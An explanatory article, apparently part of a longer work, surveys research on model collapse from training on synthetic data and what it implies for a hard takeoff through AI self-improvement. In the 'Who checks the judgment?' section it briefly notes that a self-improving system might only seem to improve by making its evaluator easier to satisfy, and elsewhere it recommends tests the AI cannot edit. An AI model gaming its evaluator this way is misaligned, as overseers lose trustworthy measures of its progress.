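In all of these examples, each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that accumulation is more realistic, since old web pages don't disappear when new ones go up. They compared the two in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to a set of measurements. The true relationship is

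y = x·w* + ε

Here x is a list of d inputs, w* holds their true weights, and ε is random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real data points. It then predicts new y values for the same inputs, and these predictions, with fresh noise added, become training data for the next model.

Earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had shown that, under replacement, the error of the nth model is

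σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Each generation adds as much error as the first, so the tenth model's error is 10 times the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation the error is instead

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The series in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations it is 1.55.

When new data are added to a growing pool, the nth batch makes up 1/n of the pool as it arrives. The current model already matches the older data on average, and it generated the new predictions, so only the new noise can change the next estimate. The rest of the pool reduces the effect of that noise by a factor of n. Error is measured in squares, so the nth generation adds 1/n² as much error as the first.

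Part of the benefit comes from training on more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a halfway case, in which developers discard all the old data but generate a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The error then grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which increases slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's. The last column shows the error if every added data point were a real measurement at the same inputs.

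| Generation | Replacement | Larger synthetic dataset each time, old data discarded | Accumulation | Only real data, same total amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model family contains it. It also assumes that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that each batch contains at least d + 2 points. Every generation must reuse the same inputs, the first real batch must stay in the pool, and each model must train on the whole pool, which after a hundred generations is a hundred times its original size. Kazdan et al. (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, relaxed the last assumption by letting data accumulate but training each generation on a fixed-size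 subset. Performance then degraded gradually, more slowly than when new data replaces old, but without the firm limit on error that comes from training on all the accumulated data.

### Why one result says collapse is avoidable and another says it isn't

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that even if only one training example in a thousand is synthetic, larger datasets can stop improving a model. They also used linear regression, but asked about a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic labels follow slightly wrong weights. When there are many more data points than inputs, the error is approximately

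σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of data points and p is the share that is synthetic. In the simplest version of the model, c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic and true labels, leaving out noise. The first term is the ordinary error from noisy data, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The second term doesn't depend on n, so if p and c stay fixed, the error levels off at p²c² as more of the same mixture is added.

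This floor can be very low. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1. At a synthetic share of 0.1 per cent, the floor is one millionth, and ordinary error stays above it until there are a million data points per input. At 10 per cent, the floor is 0.01 and starts to matter at about a hundred data points per input. The result for one example in a thousand therefore holds in the limit of endless data, but it doesn't mean that a trace of synthetic text ruins a model of ordinary size. Dohmatob and colleagues found in their runs with small language models that moderate amounts of good synthetic data delayed the gains from more training, and they expected a plateau to follow.

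The two papers disagree mainly about what to call collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that keeps rising without limit, and they compare each model with the first one. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for an error that stops falling, and they compare the model with one trained entirely on real data. The accumulation column of the table shows collapse by the second definition but not the first. The tenth model's error is only 1.55 times the first model's, but it is more than 15 times what ten real batches would have given. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit in this example, but the nine synthetic batches contribute nothing useful.

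The second comparison matters more for a hard takeoff, because a company that wants its next model to be better gains little from a guarantee that it won't be much worse. Both calculations leave out the reasons developers use synthetic data. In the regression examples, a synthetic label is only a noisy or wrong copy of a real one, whereas a worked solution or a clearer explanation might teach a model something that raw web text doesn't.

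Dohmatob and colleagues also studied the effect of model size, using a simplified stand-in for neural networks. When the synthetic data differed substantially from the real data, larger models generally degraded more. The theory predicts that larger models can degrade less once they have more adjustable features than training examples, but they still don't avoid degradation completely.

### How much fresh data is enough

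Real web data keep arriving, mixed with AI-written text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Each round adds a batch of samples to the training pool, with a share α from the current model and the rest from the real distribution. The samples have no source labels, and the next model learns from the entire pool.

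They found an exact condition for the model to converge on the truth. In each round, the share of real data in the new batch is multiplied by the batch's weight in the pool. The model converges if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit. If all batches are the same size, batch t has a weight of about 1/t. With a constant 1 per cent of real data, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which has no upper limit. So any constant share of real data is enough, however small.

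The share of real data can even fall towards zero, if the decline is slow. A share of about 1/ln t, where t is the number of rounds, falls slowly enough, but 1/√t and 1/t fall too fast. At 1/ln t, the share is still about 14 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 7 per cent after a million, so real data would hardly vanish within any number of rounds that a developer could run.

Convergence can also take impractically long. Random noise averages out as the pool grows, so its contribution to the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. Mistakes from early rounds persist because the model keeps generating data that reproduce them, and only the real data correct them. Their contribution falls in proportion to 1/N^(2(1−α)), where α is the synthetic share of each new batch. Whichever contribution falls more slowly determines the overall rate. If less than half of each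 batch is synthetic, the error of the estimated mean falls at the same rate as it would with real data alone, though from a higher level. Above half, it falls more slowly. To halve the squared error, the pool must grow 32-fold if 90 per cent of new data are synthetic, and about 10¹⁵-fold if 99 per cent are.

When the synthetic share is high, the squared error also rises before it falls. In an example that started with 20 real values and added 10 mixed ones per round, it first rose by 25 per cent when α was 0.9 and by 62 per cent when α was 0.99. With 90 to 95 per cent synthetic data and a pool of a million values, identifying and discarding the synthetic values would help about as much as having a thousand times more real data.

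These rates link model collapse to the cycle time, because people don't write new text faster when a company trains models more often. Suppose a company trains a model once a year and adds equal amounts of human and synthetic data each time. If it switches to weekly training but still generates a year's worth of synthetic data each time, the human share of each new batch drops from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, halving the error would then require a pool nearly 100 million times as large. The company could avoid this by generating less synthetic data or by recording which data are synthetic.

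Their conclusion seems to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, in which any constant share of synthetic data leaves a permanent error. But Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data come from a source whose faults never change. Turgeman and Tirer assume that the data come from the current model, whose output improves as real data correct it. When Dohmatob and colleagues let the source improve in a similar way over repeated rounds, the error again fell with more data, but it remained higher than if they had trained on the real portion alone.

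Turgeman and Tirer also assume that the model can represent the real data perfectly. Without that assumption, fresh data limit the damage but may not undo it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines the type of model behind many image generators, with a constant share of fresh data in every round. It reports that a single systematic error, called truncation, is enough to push the output progressively away from the real distribution. Turgeman and Tirer's small test is consistent with this finding. The quality of their image generator eventually stopped improving when the share of synthetic data was high.

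Rare facts also remain a weak point. If 100 of each generation's 1,000 texts are new human ones and the other 900 come from the previous model, the fact that appears once in 1,000 texts can no longer vanish for good, because a human text will eventually bring it back. In the long run, it is still missing from about two-thirds of the generations, compared with 37 per cent if all the texts were human. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) gives a way to estimate such risks from measurements of one generation, for mixtures with fixed amounts of fresh data and of the previous model's output.

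### What a checker can add

New information can come from fresh human text, but also from a person or system that can tell good output from bad, even one that never writes an example. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a verifier to the regression problem. The verifier, which could be a person or a better model, has its own estimate of the true weights and accepts a synthetic data point only if the label is close enough to what that estimate predicts. The model being trained sees only the accepted data points, not the estimate.

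Rejecting points with implausible labels reduces random error, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. In the first round, this improves the model if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges on.

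In their demonstration, Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on only 500 of the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a verifier, the generated digits degraded badly and lost variety. With a verifier, they became sharp, and Yi and colleagues describe them as visually comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

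The final generator had learned more than the 500 original images contained. The rest came through the verifier's decisions, so the experiment shows that a good verifier can substitute for missing data, not that a model can improve without outside information. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different assumptions. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied synthetic data with errors in its labels and found a sharp threshold between failure and success, whereas Yi and colleagues found a gradual change. Amin et al. (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, borrowed from boosting, a technique that combines many weak learners into a strong one, and found that concentrating labelling effort on the hardest examples improved the results.

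### When the checker is wrong

If the verifier's estimate is wrong, the model ends up wrong by the same amount. Suppose the true value is 100 and the verifier's estimate is 103. A model that starts at 110 will move towards 103, and its error will shrink from 10 to 3. If it starts at 101 instead, its error will grow from 1 to 3. The same verifier can therefore improve a poor model but make a good one worse. Yi and colleagues predict that unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the early gains will level off and may reverse, and they report experimental results consistent with this.

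This matters for recursive self-improvement because the model is supposed to get better while the verifier may stay the same. If it does, early success is poor evidence that the loop will keep working. The most useful verifiers have almost no bias about what they check. A compiler is nearly always right about whether a program is valid code, but it can't detect that the program does the wrong thing.

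A verifier can also reduce variety without introducing errors. Yi and colleagues cite work by Damien Ferbach and others on models that retrain on whichever outputs people prefer. Such a model converges on the outputs with the highest possible rating and stops producing the rest, even if the rest were good. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes research in which biased selection sped up collapse.

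Self-checks are the hardest kind of verification to justify in these mathematical models. If the verifier uses the current model's own estimate, accepting the labels closest to it leaves the model and its errors unchanged. If the model keeps the outputs to which it assigns the highest probability, it cuts off the tails of its distribution, much like the two-standard-deviation rule that halved the variance in fewer than three generations. A self-check can improve a model only if it draws on something that the model's first attempts don't. That is possible where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For instance, a model that often makes mistakes in long division might check its answers by multiplication and discard those that don't match.

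## Arguments over whether model collapse would prevent a hard takeoff

One argument that model collapse would prevent a hard takeoff goes as follows. A takeoff needs AI systems that improve themselves with less and less human help. As people withdraw, the systems will train more and more on their own output. Training on its own output makes a model worse, so the improvement should gradually stop. The weak step is the assumption that less human help means more training on the systems' own output. A system can work without people and still get information from outside itself by running programs, taking measurements or submitting proofs to a proof checker.

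In the late 1940s, John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines and thought there was a critical size for them, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Machines below that size build simpler ones, in a "degenerative" process, while those above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined complexity exactly, so nobody can calculate where a language model stands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system may have to be able to read, simulate and change a sufficiently complete description of itself before it can pass the critical size. They treat model collapse as a separate obstacle, because bad training data would harm even a system that understood itself perfectly. If so, avoiding model collapse would not by itself put a system above von Neumann's critical size.

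### Why copying isn't improvement

*Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the most developed form of the argument. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Most of the paper is about whether language models approximate it, but the argument about takeoff doesn't depend on whether they do.

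Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Let Q be the distribution of texts that the current model writes, and R the distribution that its successor learns from them. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Here H(Q) is the entropy of the current model's output, a measure of its variety, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the successor is therefore an exact copy. Finite samples and imperfect training move it away from Q, but nothing makes that movement an improvement. This objection to takeoff is more basic than model collapse, because a company that prevented all degradation would still only have a copy.

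Developers can change the result by selecting which outputs to train on. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 20 per cent of its attempts. If a checker keeps only the correct attempts, a successor that matches them perfectly will be right every time. If the checker keeps attempts at random, the successor will still be right 20 per cent of the time. If it keeps all the correct attempts and a tenth of the wrong ones, the successor will be right about 71 per cent of the time.

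A second round will produce a successor that is right 96 per cent of the time if the checker's mistakes are random, but accuracy will stay at 71 per cent if the same wrong answers pass every time. In both cases the improvement comes from the checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so Zenil and colleagues count data selection as part of the learning system.

### How much outside data keeps a model anchored

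Developers can also add outside data. Let P be the real distribution, Qₜ the model's distribution before round t, and αₜ the share of outside data in that round's training mixture. If the model learns the mixture perfectly, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P)

Each round multiplies the remaining discrepancy by 1 − αₜ, so the fraction left after many rounds is the product of all these factors.

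Suppose the outside share in round t is 1/(t+1). Successive rounds then multiply the discrepancy by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, leaving 1/(t+1) of it after t rounds. The discrepancy disappears in the long run even though the outside share falls to zero. If the share is 1/(t+1)² instead, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. They approach 1 so quickly that more than half of the initial discrepancy always remains.

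| Rounds | Discrepancy left if αₜ = 1/(t+1) | Discrepancy left if αₜ = 1/(t+1)² | Discrepancy left if αₜ is always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| No limit | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The discrepancy goes to zero if the sum of the outside shares over all rounds has no upper limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... do not, because their sum never reaches 0.65. Turgeman and Tirer's condition for bell curves has the same form, with αₜ equal to the real share of a new batch multiplied by the batch's weight in the pool.

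An earlier version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that a model must collapse whenever the share of outside data falls to zero. It also claimed that a singularity would require this, so self-training would end in an "implosion" of diversity. The proof correctly showed that the training mixture approaches the model's own distribution, but it overlooked the possibility that shrinking corrections from outside data add up without limit. The current version states that a share falling to zero can still be enough to prevent collapse. It also distinguishes being independent of people from being isolated from the world, and no longer assumes that a takeoff must lose its outside data.

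The earlier version made a better point about random errors, which the calculation above leaves out. If every round adds a random error of the same typical size to the model's average, then with an outside share of 1/(t+1), the variance of the accumulated error reaches about 34 times that of a single round after 100 rounds and keeps growing. With a constant outside share of 1 per cent, it levels off at about 50 times the single-round variance. An outside share that shrinks towards zero is therefore enough only if the random errors shrink too, for example because each model trains on a larger dataset than the last.

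*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Jingwei Chen, 2025) requires more outside influence because it seeks a guarantee that holds in every round. An entropy reservoir is Chen's term for any varied source that developers mix into the loop. If the reservoir makes up a share λ of the mixture, the model's entropy stays above λ times the reservoir's entropy, minus an allowance for imperfect training. This bound guarantees a fixed minimum only if λ stays above some positive value. The 1/(t+1) result is consistent with this, because Chen shows that the condition is sufficient for variety to survive but doesn't prove that it is necessary.

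The guaranteed minimum can be very low. A reservoir of about a million equally likely texts has an entropy of 20 bits. At a share of 10 per cent, the guarantee is 2 bits, which is the variety of four equally likely texts. Chen's examples of reservoirs include real data, human feedback, a teacher model and web search, but also a uniform distribution, which is pure noise. A loop that takes in noise can stay varied without learning anything about the world. In Chen's test, a small language model that trained repeatedly on its own randomly sampled text kept some variety while its text drifted far from real language. Entropy is a useful warning sign of model collapse, but a high value doesn't show that a model is fit to design its successor.

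### Can a model learn more from what it already has?

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out self-improvement without new data. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data a company has collected, and Y anything its models produce from those data. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a laboratory tossed ten coins and recorded seven of the results, no amount of computation will recover the other three. In the same way, a closed loop can't discover facts that its data leave open, however many training generations it runs.

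The theorem is sound, but it limits only what the data determine, and a learner with limited time has usually worked out only part of that. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so in this sense factoring it adds no information, yet the computation might take years. Axioms also determine their theorems, but nobody knows a theorem is true until somebody proves it. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish the information that data contain from the part a learner can reach with a given amount of computation. That part can grow while the data stay the same.

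This reply is especially strong for AI research, because much of what AI researchers study is computation. The code, training data, random seed and hardware largely determine the result of a training run, so a company can find out which of two optimisers works better by running both, without collecting any new text. The data-processing inequality limits a system much more when it is used to determine whether a drug is safe.

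Zenil and colleagues tested the idea on 48 hidden rules from a collection of 11,250, each of which generates a string of zeros and ones. Each method was given the first 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on the 16 digits got 54 per cent right, hardly better than guessing. A program that averaged the predictions of every rule in the collection that fitted the 16 digits got 75 per cent right. Letting the program search longer rules improved its predictions, even though the observed digits stayed the same. However, the comparison favours the program, because the researchers gave it information about the hidden rule by supplying a collection that contained it.

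In another test, they ran three loops for 14 cycles, and each loop started with eight true digits. The first loop added its own prediction to the evidence every cycle, and ended with 54 per cent accuracy and the correct rule in 1 of the 48 cases. The second received one true digit per cycle, at a random position, and reached 99 per cent accuracy and found the rule in 42 cases. In the third, the program chose which digit to ask for. It found all 48 rules and needed about five cycles on average instead of seven.

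All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement didn't show which were improving. Zenil and colleagues call the source of true digits a verifier, but it supplied answers rather than judging proposals. The test therefore mainly compares loops with and without new data. The gain from choosing the digits matters more for takeoff, because it shows how a system that is better at research could learn more from each measurement.

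### Better code and algorithms

The main counter-argument is that a takeoff would come mostly from better code and algorithms, which don't require a model to imitate its predecessor's text. Suppose an AI system writes 100 versions of a kernel, of which 99 are slow or wrong. Engineers time them, check their results against the old kernel's, and install the best one. The next model trains faster without learning to imitate any of the 100, so model collapse doesn't apply.

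Errors can still build up in the software. A kernel might pass every test but slightly distort the arithmetic in rare cases, and later code might depend on it. But engineers can go back to an earlier version of the code, whereas it is much harder to recover a fact that has disappeared from a model's training data if nobody kept the original text. The best checks are timings on real hardware, tests that the AI system can't edit, and a comparison of complete training runs with the old and new code.

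Zenil and colleagues accept this point and say that a model has a real signal of improvement when it writes faster code and measures it against a trusted benchmark. They argue that a takeoff needs what they call symbolic model synthesis, in which a system builds explicit programs, equations or other models, works out their consequences, tests them independently and keeps those that survive. They allow that a neural network could do all of this itself. Their title says that the singularity isn't near without symbolic model synthesis, but they also write that leading models such as Fable and Astra already use parts of it and no longer count as purely statistical language models. The remaining disagreement is about whether the tests are general and reliable enough to support continued improvement.

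Most published research can't settle whether model collapse would prevent a hard takeoff. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside measure, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the measure or the way it improves. Nearly all of the papers they survey are about the bounded kind. A system that keeps making a kernel faster will eventually approach the limits of the chip. To keep improving, it has to find a new problem worth solving, and it can't do that with a timing test.

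### Data as the limiting input

Even if AI-written code improves without model collapse, the new algorithms still need data to learn from. A better optimiser brings a model closer to the best fit that its architecture and data allow, but once the model is close, further optimisation adds little. A more efficient algorithm can free computing power for a larger model, but neither improvement adds facts that are missing from the data.

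How much a limited supply of data would slow a takeoff depends on how easily better algorithms can replace data. If the supply is fixed, an elasticity of substitution below 1 between algorithms and data would cap progress, as it would for AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden's simulations give no estimate for data because they treat it as part of software.

Some algorithms reduce the need for data. Epoch's estimate of the returns to research on data efficiency in reinforcement learning was above the threshold for acceleration, although it doesn't cover pretraining on text. AI systems can also produce an almost unlimited supply of programming and mathematics problems with checkable answers. An AI researcher needs these subjects most, so a system short of human text might still improve at AI research while remaining ignorant of many other things. The shortage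 would be a more serious obstacle for a system meant to surpass people at everything.

Model collapse applies directly to synthetic data that developers make on purpose. Tests and proof checkers can remove wrong answers from such data, but they can't show which kinds of problem are missing. Developers would also have to count rare cases in the synthetic data and test each model on human text kept out of training. If a model's scores rise on common tasks but fall on rare ones, the tails of the distribution may be disappearing.

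Model collapse also applies to AI-written text that developers collect from the web. In the earlier version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues extended the argument to groups of models that learn from one another's output. They pointed out that such a group keeps reinforcing any error its members share, so web text from many different models isn't necessarily a safe source. The best checks would be records of when and how a text was written, along with archives from before language models were common.

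AI-written text on the web is unlikely to stop a hard takeoff that is already under way. It can affect another model only after people publish it and developers collect it. If an AI system went from human level to far beyond it in six months, much of the text it had put on the web would arrive too late to influence its successors. Its developer could also stop collecting new web pages for those six months. Web contamination could still weaken the systems that start a takeoff, or delay their arrival.

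### Who checks the judgment?

The mathematics of lost tails applies only indirectly when an AI system influences its successor through its judgments. A judge that keeps rewarding the same kind of research idea can still remove the alternatives, and it can also lower the standard without anyone noticing. Zenil and colleagues point out that Good's argument depends on the evaluator staying reliable while the system changes. Otherwise, the system may seem to improve because it has made the evaluator easier to satisfy.

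Research on models that revise their own work gives some reason for concern. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original, and it pulled the translations towards the revising model's own habits. They also cite Huang and others, who found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. Nearly all the newer systems in their survey therefore use an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

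A different model may not be a fully independent judge either. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of language models predict sequences of digits and compared the parts of their predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain. The correlation was 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. They chose this comparison after another one had shown no family effect, and they call the result exploratory. Still, it is consistent with the concern that a model may overlook the same mistakes as another model in its family.

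Setting the direction of research is the hardest kind of judgment to check. Chen and colleagues divide it into verifying results and choosing what deserves evaluation. An AI system can often verify a result by repeating the experiment with different random seeds or on a larger model. To find out whether the system chose well, a company would also have to run some of the experiments the system rejected and compare the results. Small experiments might settle many of these cases within hours. But if testing a choice requires a full training run that takes three months, the company can complete at most four such tests a year if it runs them one at a time. To run more, it would have to divide its chips among simultaneous tests.

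## Experiments on repeated training with generated text and images

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree with the mathematics. When each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the text or images get noticeably worse within ten training generations. When developers keep the original data and add to it, the average error usually stays stable. The effect on rare cases is less clear, because some of the best-known experiments measured little besides average error.

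### Wikipedia text, rewritten again and again

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write a synthetic version of the collection. For every block of 64 tokens in the original, it wrote the next 64. The next model trained on the synthetic version and wrote its own, and so on for nine generations. The researchers ran the sequence five times with different random seeds.

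The researchers measured the damage by the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, and perplexity worsened only slightly. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the second also used ten passes through the data instead of five.

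One prompt described how medieval masons built English church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about Revival architecture, which called a church 18th-century but dated it to the late 19th century. The next model mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

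The later models wrote more text that was very likely under the first model, which suggests a loss of variety. But they also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced, because errors had built up. To test whether repeated phrases were the cause, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition. This doubled the perplexity, and the models were at least as prone to collapse as before.

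The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. At each step they kept only the five most probable continuations, which left out unlikely text. This resembles the rule in the bell-curve example that discarded extreme values and halved the variance in fewer than three generations. The experiment therefore combines the effect of finite samples with a systematic bias, and it can't show how much each contributed. However, the prompts always came from the original articles, which may have kept the output closer to human text.

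### Image generators and fresh data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of repeatedly training image models on generated images. In the fully synthetic loop, each new model trains only on images from earlier models. In the synthetic augmentation loop, it also trains on a fixed set of real images. In the fresh data loop, every generation gets new real images as well as synthetic ones. The researchers trained each model from scratch. The main experiments used StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The researchers separately measured how realistic the generated images were and how much of the variety of real images they covered.

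In the fully synthetic loop, the quality and variety of the images fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation. By the tenth generation, the generated digits were illegible.

Alemohammad and colleagues then set the generators to favour typical images, a common practice because such images usually look better. This preserved quality, but variety fell even faster. The digits stayed realistic but converged towards a single version of each numeral, a problem that anyone inspecting the images one at a time would have missed.

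Adding a fixed set of real images only slowed the decline, but adding enough fresh real images stopped it. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delays an inevitable loss, though later research suggests that the loss can be avoided. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Quentin Bertrand and others found that the augmentation loop doesn't have to collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough. In their setup, however, each model started from its predecessor's parameters, which isn't how companies usually build a new leading model. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports a training method that fully prevents the decline in the augmentation loop without new outside information. The result of Alemohammad and colleagues may therefore depend on the use of ordinary training methods.

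### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacement and accumulation on three kinds of data. For text, they pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories for young children. Over five generations, every model's error rose under replacement and stayed the same or fell under accumulation.

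The difference was also visible in the stories. After five generations of accumulation, the smallest model could still write a coherent passage about a boy who looks after a garden. With replacement, the same kind of model wrote about a grandmother so happy that she screamed as she watched a girl look back at her original clothes.

Accumulation also gave the later models more training data. To check whether this explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the synthetic dataset grow just as fast but discarded the earlier data. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The decline was faster at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose probable tokens more often.

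The "real" stories in this experiment were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They still served as an anchor because those two models were not part of the training loop and their stories never changed. This fits the theory in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the source is stable. TinyStories is also an easy test because stories at a kindergarten reading level contain few obscure facts that a model could lose.

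The researchers also trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules and repeated the process for eight generations. When they replaced the earlier data with each generation's output, most of the increase in error came in the first generation trained on synthetic data. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the error stayed about the same.

The results for faces were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, the models eventually produced essentially one face. Under accumulation, which keeps all the old data, the error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but rarer features such as glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared.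 Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and others in which a different image generator with a much smaller dataset deteriorated quickly even under accumulation, a discrepancy they couldn't explain.

### Larger models and fixed-size samples

Kazdan et al. repeated the comparison on much larger language models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's instruction-following dataset. Each of the ten generations produced about 12,500 new examples. The models collapsed when the new examples replaced the earlier data, but the error stayed stable when they were added to it.

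In the Gemma test, accumulation still worked at 27 billion parameters. This is useful evidence because larger models might have been more vulnerable. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several papers in which larger models or datasets made collapse worse. But fine-tuning on roughly 12,500 to 125,000 examples is a much milder test than pretraining, since a model has already learned most of what it knows before fine-tuning.

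Because full accumulation makes each training run larger than the last, Kazdan et al. also trained each model on a fixed-size random sample of the growing pool. If every generation adds the same amount of data, real data make up on average 10 per cent of the tenth model's sample and 1 per cent of the hundredth model's.

Kazdan et al. tried this in five settings, including fine-tuning and pretraining on TinyStories. The error grew faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They think model collapse is unlikely in practice, partly because people keep writing new text and developers filter their data. However, they use "collapse" to mean that a model becomes useless, and a company that wants a better successor would be in trouble even if its models only stopped improving.

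Kazdan et al. used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to generate 55,000 usable answers, and fine-tuned models on different mixtures of these answers and real examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the error. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always increased it. Some datasets containing only real examples gave better results than mixtures of synthetic examples and ten times as many real ones.

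The researchers removed only answers that were too long, so the result is weak evidence about carefully selected synthetic data. Even unselected data sometimes helped in the TinyStories test, where training on several generations of accumulated data could produce a lower error on the original kind of story than training on the original data alone. In the regression calculation, by contrast, the extra synthetic batches contributed nothing useful.

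### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

Training many generations to find out whether a rare category will survive takes a lot of computation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* describes a method that needs less and tests it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. T-shirts were the common category and bags the rare one. Each model trained on 128 images, a mix of new real images and images generated by the previous model, and the loop ran for six rounds. The researchers focused on the most typical bags, defined as those a classifier recognised most confidently. They counted a run as a failure if the share of these bags ended below half its original level.

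To forecast the risk after six rounds, they trained many separate models for one round, with different numbers of bags in the training data, and recorded what each model generated. From this they calculated how likely each possible number of bags was in the next round's data. They then applied this step repeatedly and compared the forecast with the results of complete runs.

The table shows the results when bags made up 20 per cent of the real data. In two of the four cases, the researchers also added random noise to the codes from which the model generated its images.

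| Fresh images out of 128 | Noise added | Forecast failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 35% | 42% |
| 72 | No | 11% | 9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35% | 35% |
| 112 | Yes | 10% | 8% |

In the third case, the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share after six rounds. A developer who only counted categories would have missed this, because the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags. The noise had turned typical bags into odd ones and had made some T-shirts look enough like bags to be counted as bags.

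The risk of failure was higher for rarer categories. The researchers tested 16 combinations without noise, in which bags made up 1.25 to 12.5 per cent of the real data and each round included 16 to 76 fresh images. The risk of failure was above 20 per cent in 15 of them.

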